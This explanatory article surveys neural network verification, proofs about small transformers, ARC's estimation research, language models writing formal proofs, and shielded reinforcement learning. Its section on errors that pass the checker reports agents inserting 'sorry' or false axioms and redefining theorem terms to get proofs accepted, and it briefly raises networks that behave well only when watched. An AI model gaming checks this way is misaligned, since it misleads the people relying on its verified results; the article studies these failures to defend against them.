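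### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets.

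The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network on property 1. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took one to three seconds per network, excluding start-up time. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware.

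Alpha-beta-CROWN won, with answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results on some of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Set | Task of the networks | Weights per network | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Classifying encoded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
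| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Classifying images, mostly with weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | Classifying images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The overall figure of 94% depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, whose networks are among the smallest, and without that set the figure is 91%. The proposers of several image sets also removed problems that a simple method could solve. For the traffic signs, the tools found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties.

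A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has almost two thousand times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of the VGGNet16 problems. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers also multiply computed values by each other, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

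Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained this way to the 2026 competition. One of them classifies 57% of its test images correctly, but alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 35% that the answer stays correct under small changes to the image. Even for these six networks, 5% of 60,000 problems remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen selected 60 problems for the competition, including 36 that alpha-beta-CROWN had either failed to solve or taken more than 100 seconds on. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

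### How close the proofs come to language models

The safeNLP networks classify sentences, but the proofs don't cover the separate language model that does most of the processing. That model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies, for example by whether the sentence asks if a chatbot is human. Each proof concerns the smallest box that contains the lists for various rephrasings of a sentence. It shows that the small network classifies every point in the box the same way, but a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

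Language models are transformers, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is among the largest that researchers have proved anything about. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on others. The findings concern the first two layers of the version with 124 million weights and the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which is almost three times as large. They apply only to individual attention calculations in small regions around a few sample inputs, so they don't limit what text the models produce.

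Linear bounds work well on small networks, but on GPT-2 they did worse than plain intervals. An attention score is a sum of many products. The linear method bounds each product separately, so errors that would cancel in the whole sum add up instead, as the worst cases did in Moore's proof about the 16-cycle protocol. The interval method did better because it bounded the whole expression at once.

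*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2 about one behaviour, closing a quotation. The proof is about a component that the researchers built, not the model's own mechanism. It covers only a declared set of inputs, and the researchers give a counterexample outside that set. In September 2026 the developers of NeuralSAT, another verifier in the competition, released a first method aimed at larger GPT models.

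### Small changes around chosen inputs

Most of the image problems above concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. For the vision transformers, each of an image's 3,072 colour values may stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale of 255. That allows up to 3^3072 different images, far more than anyone could test, so a proof can cover images that testing would miss.

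Researchers use local robustness because they lack a better specification. Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a cat", but it is easy to write "every image this close to the photo gets the same label". This is a weak substitute, because a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it but is useless. A proof about a hundred photos also does not extend to the next one. The share of test images with a proof is a useful estimate of how often new images would be safe, but the estimate is statistical, not a proof, and depends on new images resembling the test set.

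The ACAS Xu properties are stronger because they cover wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Some of the competition's controller problems go further and cover every state within set limits, which is feasible because the controllers have only a few inputs. These proofs also need a model of the machine being controlled. In one set of problems, the model of a flying drone is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

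None of the ten ACAS Xu properties covers collisions. Each concerns a single piece of advice, but an aircraft follows a series of instructions, and every turn changes the inputs for the next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop. They divided the possible states of the two aircraft into a grid and worked backwards from collisions to see which starting positions could lead to one. When they could not prove the system safe, they made the grid finer, until they found cases in which the original networks also led to a collision. Their result concerns an early prototype, but it came five years after Katz and colleagues had proved most of their properties for the same kind of network. As with IronFleet, the specification left out a requirement, in this case that following the advice would not lead to a collision.

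### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proof about AMD's K5 covered every rounding step of the division program. Most neural network verifiers instead treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, although it runs in floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer working from left to right in double precision, and rounding down, gets 0 because double precision cannot represent 2^53 + 1. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

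The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between the computer that runs the verifier and the one that runs the network. Rounding errors are normally tiny and matter only when a score is very close to a limit, but an attacker can look for those cases. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images that change a network's answer even though a verifier has certified the network as robust around them. The danger is greater if the attacker can also choose the network's weights. One remedy is to include rounding in the proof, and another is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers.

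Verifiers themselves also use floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues chose it for Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it exceeded one millionth, but they state that this does not guarantee correct results. Nqthm and ACL2 do not trade exactness for speed in this way.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a competition between verification tools. In the small network, the property "y is at most 2" is true. But if the judges allow small errors in the inputs, a tool could submit x1 = 1.00005, which gives y = 2.0001, as a counterexample. Under the rules before 2026, a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could both have counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require inputs to be exactly within their limits. They still give points for a counterexample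 whose output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, but they no longer use it to penalize a tool that claims a proof.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In VNN-COMP, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties in the main track in 2026. Agate had 955 penalties, which its developer blames at least partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty was for a false proof.

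The judges can also miss false proofs, because they usually don't know the right answer and notice an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the proposers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

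SobolBox is a clearer case. It searches for the extreme outputs of a network by sampling and optimization, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them as verified, including 115 for ACAS Xu, because they matched the other tools' answers. A tool can therefore score well by giving answers that are usually right, even if it has proved none of them.

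Some sets of problems now test the verifiers themselves. One consists of networks that encode logical formulas with known solutions, much like the construction above. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary search methods. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their verifier received its only penalty on it.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes such checks more important. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It received no penalties, which is good evidence that it works but does not prove it. Researchers have begun to build neural network verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check, as Centaur did with its SAT solver. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs in future competitions.

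## The max-of-K transformer: proofs built on understanding a trained model

Brock and Hunt could divide the FM9001 proof into lemmas because they knew what each module was for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover similar knowledge about a trained network by working out its algorithm from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge can supply the lemmas for a proof.

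### The task and the theorem

The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4. For example, the correct output for 9, 41, 7 and 23 is 41. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task from different random starting points. They trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible ones. On average the networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

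Each network is a transformer reduced to a single attention step and about 8,300 weights. The attention step gives each of the four numbers a share of attention, and the shares add up to 1. The network then scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Each score is mainly an average of the four numbers' contributions, weighted by their shares, with a small direct contribution from the last number in the sequence.

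The property to prove is a lower bound on accuracy over all possible sequences. Each proof consists of a procedure that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a general argument that

bound(M) ≤ accuracy(M)

for every network M of this design. Running the procedure on one network's weights completes the proof for that network. The paper presents the general arguments as ordinary mathematics, with some steps only sketched, and leaves the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to future work.

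Because the inequality holds for every M, nobody has to trust the account of how the network works. If the account is wrong, the procedure returns a bound that is low but still valid. Nqthm's heuristics were safe for the same reason. The general argument still applies after retraining, so one only has to run the procedure again.

### Running every input

The simplest procedure finds the exact accuracy by running the network on every sequence and counting the correct answers. With a vocabulary of v numbers, there are v^K sequences of length K, and each additional position multiplies the work by at least v. The procedure takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations for sequences of four numbers. For sequences of twenty, it would take about 2^148 operations, which is 2^70 times the number used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

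### What the attention does

Gross and colleagues examined one network in detail and then confirmed their findings on all 151. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The number 15 therefore gets about 97% of the attention in the sequence 10, 12, 15, 11, but only about 53% in 14, 14, 14, 15. Sequences are hardest when other numbers are close to the maximum.

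The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing its effect on attention left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. The copying works for all numbers above about 6. Smaller numbers matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

### How one check covers many sequences

There are 20 × 20 = 400 sequences that begin with two numbers below 20 and end in 20, 12. Checking only the 20 sequences whose first two numbers are equal covers all 400.

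To see why, choose a wrong answer. Let v_x be how strongly attending to the number x favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let p_x be the attention x attracts before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. Let C and D be the totals from the other two positions. The wrong answer's lead from attention when the first two numbers are x and y is then

s(x, y) = (C + v_x·p_x + v_y·p_y) / (D + p_x + p_y)

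If both numbers are x, or both are y, the lead is

s(x, x) = (C + 2·v_x·p_x) / (D + 2·p_x)

s(y, y) = (C + 2·v_y·p_y) / (D + 2·p_y)

Adding the numerators of the last two fractions and dividing by the sum of their denominators gives s(x, y). The result always lies between the two fractions, just as the average speed of a trip lies between the speeds of its two legs. So if the wrong answer loses for x, x and for y, y, it also loses for x, y. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for the small effects of position.

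If the network passes only 18 of the 20 checks, the proof counts 18 × 18 = 324 sequences as correct and treats the rest as errors. The saving grows quickly with K. With eighteen free positions instead of two, the same 20 checks would cover 20^18 sequences.

This proof considers only the largest number, the last number and one other number, so the number of operations it takes grows with v³ instead of v^K. For K = 4 it takes 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer than running every input would take. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly sequences that the networks get right but the proof cannot cover, because it assumes the worst order of the numbers and the worst effect of position.

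### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

To get below v³, a proof must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One way is to group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case within that group. The required gap depends on the sequence but is typically 1 to 5. The proof does not cover sequences in which a smaller number is closer to the largest than this gap. These make up about 7% of all sequences for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

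Another way is to bound parts of the score separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another contributes −10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Moore's proof for the 16-cycle biphase mark protocol failed because of the same step. Gross and colleagues recover much of the lost precision by first averaging one part for each value of the shared variable and moving that average into the other part. This makes the bound in the example exactly 0, and it raises the guaranteed accuracy in the actual proofs from 34.9% to 70.2%.

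Combining these methods in different ways gave 100 proof strategies with costs below v³, or 102 with the two already described. Gross and colleagues also applied the strategies to 604 networks trained on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. The results for some of the strategies are:

| Proof strategy | Operations, K = 4 | Accuracy proved, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Accuracy proved, K = 20 |
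|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^148 | Not feasible |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^24 | 52.6% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^24 | 32.1% |

For K = 20, the proof that takes three numbers at a time finishes in under two minutes. The proofs in the last three rows take about the same number of operations at this size. Their operation counts grow at different rates as networks get larger, so the weaker bounds would only be worth using on networks much bigger than these.

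Gross and colleagues also measured how much of a network each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the values it looks up instead of deriving from the interpretation. A proof that runs every input leaves about 2^30 such values, and the shorter proofs leave 2^12 to 2^14. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tends to be better for networks that fit the interpretation more closely. This supports using the bounds to grade an interpretation, although the relationship is loose and was measured on only one task.

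A proof of this kind isn't worth the effort just to measure average accuracy, because testing 10,000 random sequences would estimate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But the proofs also bound accuracy separately on different groups of sequences, so they still provide some guarantee if an adversary chooses which sequences the network receives.

### Small errors that add up

The simplified proofs replace the attention scores by their main pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. What remains looks like noise, and it is small. But the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together, and a short proof has to bound the noise without carrying out the whole multiplication. For one network, different ways of doing this gave the following bounds on how much the noise can change the difference between two attention scores:

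| Method | Bound on the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest separately | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a list of numbers | 43 |
| Work through the sizes of the entries, one matrix after another | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7. The actual noise is therefore harmless, but a bound of 97 doesn't rule out noise large enough to outweigh a difference of 13 between two numbers. In otherwise similar proofs, switching to the method that gives this bound reduced the accuracy proved for this network from 64% to 29%.

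The reason is that noise mostly cancels, while a worst-case bound has to assume that it doesn't. If every entry of the four matrices were 1 or −1 at random, each entry of their product would be a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1. These would largely cancel, leaving a total of around 181, but the worst case is 32,768. Moore's crude bounds combined a handful of quantities, and a later analysis could work out how they were related. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a trained model cancel. If they are right, better interpretability will not remove the problem.

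The authors announced an extension to a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition. This would test the method on ReLU units, which the max-of-K networks lack. The 2026 proofs about parts of GPT-2 concern larger networks but do not address accuracy on a whole task.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the max-of-K work, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now aims for estimates, which can be wrong, instead of proofs. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, produces an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. For the random matrices above, this would give an estimated total near 0, give or take 181.

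ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it has not fully defined. The main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, gives an example from number theory. Each number below 2^30 counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average. If 60 of 100 tested numbers have an even number of prime factors, their values sum to 20, so sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. The mechanistic method starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, then corrects only for the 100 known values, which gives 20/2^30, or almost 0.

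The rule matters because training may have produced a network that behaves well whenever anyone is likely to look.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design and any desired precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that design. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes how the team moved from its earlier experiments to theoretical work on networks with random weights, which are simpler to analyse.

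The latest major result is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a network of plain layers like those in ACAS Xu. Bound propagation passes a range for each quantity from layer to layer, whereas their method passes averages, variances and further statistics called cumulants, which describe how a distribution differs from a bell curve.

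The two-unit network from the ACAS Xu section shows the first step. Its output is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for such a z is √2/√(2π), or 0.564, so the average output is 1.128. This calculation doesn't require running any samples through the network. In later layers the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method has to track more cumulants, beyond the mean and variance, to get a precise answer.

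Wu and colleagues prove that for a network with n units per layer, the method can reach a given small error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the units compute polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which sampling is likely to miss. ARC also reports fairly general methods for other problems that involve averages of random products.

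All of this concerns random weights, and the guarantee holds on average over them. Training gives weights structure, which can make the estimates wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch training, record structure as it appears, and give it to the estimator as advice. ARC says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

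### The distance to a deployed language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10^5000 possible inputs, but the main obstacle to a proof is the model's structure. If a proof that considers three tokens at a time worked for such a model, the formula for the number of operations would give roughly 10^21 to 10^22, at most a few percent of what it took to train GPT-3. But that proof requires a model with a single attention step whose output is a weighted average, and language models have many layers, with other components between the attention steps.

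With more layers, the bounds would have to be far tighter. Suppose each layer's bound on the noise is twice the true value, and these errors multiply. After 100 layers, the bound would be 2^100, or about 10^30, times too large. To keep the total within a factor of 2, each layer's bound could be only 0.7% too large. In the max-of-K network, bounding four matrices one after another gave a result about 50 times too large.

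The guarantees would also have to be much stronger. The best of the shorter proofs leaves 4.7% of sequences uncovered. A proof that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million would have to cut that share by a factor of about 47,000, and the model would have to be that reliable.

Heuristic estimates could avoid the worst-case bounds, but their error may grow quickly with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when the method tracks cumulants up to order 3, doubling the number of layers can multiply the limit on its squared error by eight. The method would also need to work on trained weights and real text, whose distribution nobody can write down. For text, ARC is willing to learn the distribution from samples, reasoning that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimized to look good to people.

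Both approaches also need a specification. For the max-of-K model, the specification is one line: "Output the largest number." For a language model, someone would have to define a function that scores any output as good or bad. The Alignment Research Center account calls this task the most neglected part of the programme.

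## Language models that write proofs

The proofs about max-of-K networks concern a trained model, but a trained model can also write proofs about other things, such as a program or a chip. These proofs don't establish anything about the model that wrote them, but if they take little effort to produce, they could remove the need for experts to find lemmas and invariants, which limited every hardware case.

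### Propose, check and try again

Language models usually write proofs in a loop with a prover. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use a simple version:

1. The model receives a specification with gaps for the program and its proof.
2. It fills the gaps with code, lemmas and proof steps.
3. A script looks for known tricks, such as commands that switch off checking, and the prover checks the completed file.
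4. If either finds a problem, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times for most tasks.

The hardest thing to propose is often an invariant. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. It keeps two numbers, cur and res. In each round it moves the last digit of cur to the end of res:

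| Round | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

The specification defines a function rev by rev(0, r) = r and, for c above 0, rev(c, r) = rev(c without its last digit, r followed by that digit). The correct answer R is rev(123, 0). Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, proposed the invariant

rev(cur, res) = R

This invariant is true at the start, and each round preserves it by the definition of rev. At the end cur is 0, so res = R. The full version also handles negative numbers and results that do not fit into 32 bits. The model needed three official checks and about two minutes for the whole proof of about 150 lines. The benchmark's own proof, public since May 2026, contains almost the same invariant, so the model may have learned it in training.

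Users don't have to trust the language model, because the prover checks the finished proof. If the prover is sound, a bad suggestion can only waste time, like a bad choice of induction by Nqthm. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests commands and the Isabelle prover validates them.

The size of the checker matters more when the proof writer is unreliable. The prover Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, and other people have written independent kernels. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, used a second kernel to check two large proofs, one of them 28,600 lines long. No person has to read those lines to know that the theorem follows. By contrast, the verifiers Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT solver, which is a much larger program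 to trust.

### Results on verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues call their task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes programs from informal descriptions. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Some are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, some are for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and the rest are in Lean. The main experiments tested nine models on the tasks that passed quality checks, excluding one large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

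The tasks differ between the languages, which makes the success rates hard to compare. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, therefore specified the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three:

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Vericoding, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 56% | 26% | 9% |
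| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash, also the algorithm requested | 40% | 25% | 8% |

Models did best in Dafny, where the solver finds many proof steps automatically. On AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 12% in both Verus and Lean, so the ranking of those two languages depends on the model.

These figures are already out of date. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. On its first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 97.5% of the problem descriptions, but when given programs with their specifications, it proved only 13.8% of them correct. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from a version of the benchmark with 1,007 problems. Three agents (models that can run tools themselves) worked in parallel for 35 hours, at a total cost of $1,792. The median proof took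 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 wrote proofs in Lean instead of Verus, with up to 40 official checks per theorem and unlimited trial runs. Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the tool they were testing, therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so feedback from the verifier made a large difference. Results also depended on the model. On a sample of ten theorems, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

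Large programs remain harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write and prove whole collections of modules in Lean, based on existing software. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 collections within 90 minutes. Success depended on building lemmas that many proofs could share, much as Hunt reused his theorems about selectors. In one comparison, the other agents and settings proved 84% of the specifications that had needed no helper lemma, but only 51% of those that had needed a chain of at least four. These agents used earlier models than the October experiments, so the current limit is probably higher.

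Lwin's system produced accepted proofs for all 672 problems of PutnamBench, a set of formalized competition problems. Bursuc and colleagues mention that Seed-Prover, together with a separate geometry engine, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both results are evidence of mathematical ability, but they are little evidence of an ability to verify chips, which first requires people to agree on what the theorem should be.

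### A multiprocessor proof written mostly by agents

In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, Lee and Kang (2026) used Rocq, the prover formerly called Coq, to verify a RISC-V design with any number of cores. Each core, like the FM9801, can start instructions out of order.

Several cores sharing a memory are harder to specify than one. Suppose x and y are both 0. One core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y, while a second core reads y and then x. The specification has to allow the second core to get 1 for y but 0 for x, because either core may carry out its two steps in reverse order. But if a core reads the same address twice, it must not get a new value first and an older one second. Lee and Kang's theorem is that, for every program, the hardware can only behave in ways that the specification allows.

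Lee and Kang designed the hardware, the specifications and the initial invariants, and Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proofs. The agents needed approval to change the design or a specification, but they could change invariants and lemmas freely, because these do not affect the theorem's statement.

One agent found that an intermediate specification left out information about pending reads, so it allowed behaviour that the next level forbade. The agent also proposed the correct repair. But agents needed help with atomic instructions, which read and change a memory location in one step. An agent had specified that such a write always reaches memory after the core's earlier writes, while the hardware can make it visible sooner. A prover can show that a design and a specification disagree, but someone has to decide which is wrong. Lee and Kang suggested a rule that allows the write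 to become visible sooner.

The finished design passed the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports. The proof replaces the caches with a simple model of memory, and the design lacks some features of fast commercial cores, such as register renaming.

Other hardware projects use models for narrower tasks. *Rtl2lean* (2026) describes a tool that translates register-transfer designs into Lean and has a model generate intermediate lemmas. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) mentions work in which GPT-4 suggested invariants for several RISC-V processors. Conventional tools then checked the designs, partly with the kind of induction that SAL used for the biphase mark protocol.

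### Errors that pass the checker

A checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, so one way to cheat is to add a false axiom. In Dafny, the command to assume "false" makes everything after it provable. Lean has a similar command, "sorry", which accepts a statement without proof. Such tricks are easy to detect. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and Serbanuta and colleagues accepted only its three standard ones. Agents try these or similar tricks. In Vero, the grader rejected as cheating 14% of the specifications that the best agent left unproved.

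An agent can also change what the theorem means. In Lwin's example, the proof file redefines IsGreatest, a Lean term for the greatest element of a set, to mean any element. The theorem that 3 is the greatest element of {3, 7} then becomes provable, although its text is unchanged. Lwin's system therefore rejects files that redefine a name used in the theorem.

Other theorems are true but establish almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method for generating Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs contained no requirement on the result, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would terminate, and the 99.1% does not measure how many were correct. The example program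 that the method gives the model also lacked such a requirement.

A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also explain the failures.

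People make such mistakes too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected samples of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Xie and colleagues found 60 weak specifications by testing specifications on wrong answers, which a complete specification should reject. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. It accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

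Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors in their benchmark. These proofs cannot reveal a requirement missing from the specification, such as speed, which the FM8501's theorem also left out. On AlgoVeri, models sometimes proved the correctness of a simpler, slower algorithm than the one requested.

### Which costs would fall

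Finding lemmas has become much faster, at least for small programs. The general theory behind Moore's biphase mark proof took him about a month, while a model can now generate and test many lemmas in an afternoon. Lee and Kang's proof suggests that this also helps with large hardware designs, as long as people who understand the design divide up the problem.

Repairing proofs should also take less work. After a change like Moore's move from the FM8502 to the FM9001, a model could start from the old proof and the prover's error messages, and retry until the proof works. There is less evidence for this, however. *PROMISE* (2026) uses the proofs of the seL4 kernel as a test because new proofs there have to stay valid while the code keeps changing. In Vero, some agents rewrote one part of a program and broke proofs elsewhere. Ye and colleagues leave testing routine maintenance to future work.

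Deciding what to specify still takes a lot of work. A model can draft a specification, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on its first attempt for only 57% of the VeriContest problems, even though competition problems have unusually precise descriptions. Most of the bugs that escaped Intel's proofs came from wrong specifications, which would not have been caught by making proofs easier to produce.

Someone also still has to compare the implementation model with the real system. For example, the Lean proofs for VeriContest are about translations of Rust programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translations on a total of 19,555 test cases and found no differences, but they did not test the others this way. For a chip, engineers would still spend months testing samples.

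Human labour is only one of the obstacles to verifying trained networks. Verifiers for the ACAS Xu networks already work without human-written lemmas, and are limited by the number of cases they must check. The max-of-K proofs did depend on human insight, which a language model might provide. But if there is no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel, no proof writer can find one. Plans that rely on AI-written proofs to make AI agents safe also need a specification of safe behaviour, which skill at proving theorems does not provide.

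## Proved rules around an unproved learner

Nobody has proved much about how large language models behave. Engineers can instead leave the learning system unverified and pass its actions through a guard, a component that blocks or replaces actions that break a stated rule. People design the guard, so they can specify and verify it much as they would a processor.

### Shielding, and a tank of hot water

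Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built such guards for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards which to prefer. They call the guard a shield. It has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.

The shield comes from a rule and an abstract model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action. Together they define a game. At each step the environment does something the model allows, and the system then chooses an action. The system wins if it never breaks the rule.

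To solve the game, a program starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the set, and repeats this until no more can be removed. From any remaining state, the system can keep the rule forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

The paper's example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear. The learner has to work out how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

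Suppose the level is a whole number of litres and must stay below 100. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Most the level can rise | Highest safe level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 litres | 97 litres |
| 2 | 4 litres | 95 litres |
| 3 | 6 litres | 93 litres |

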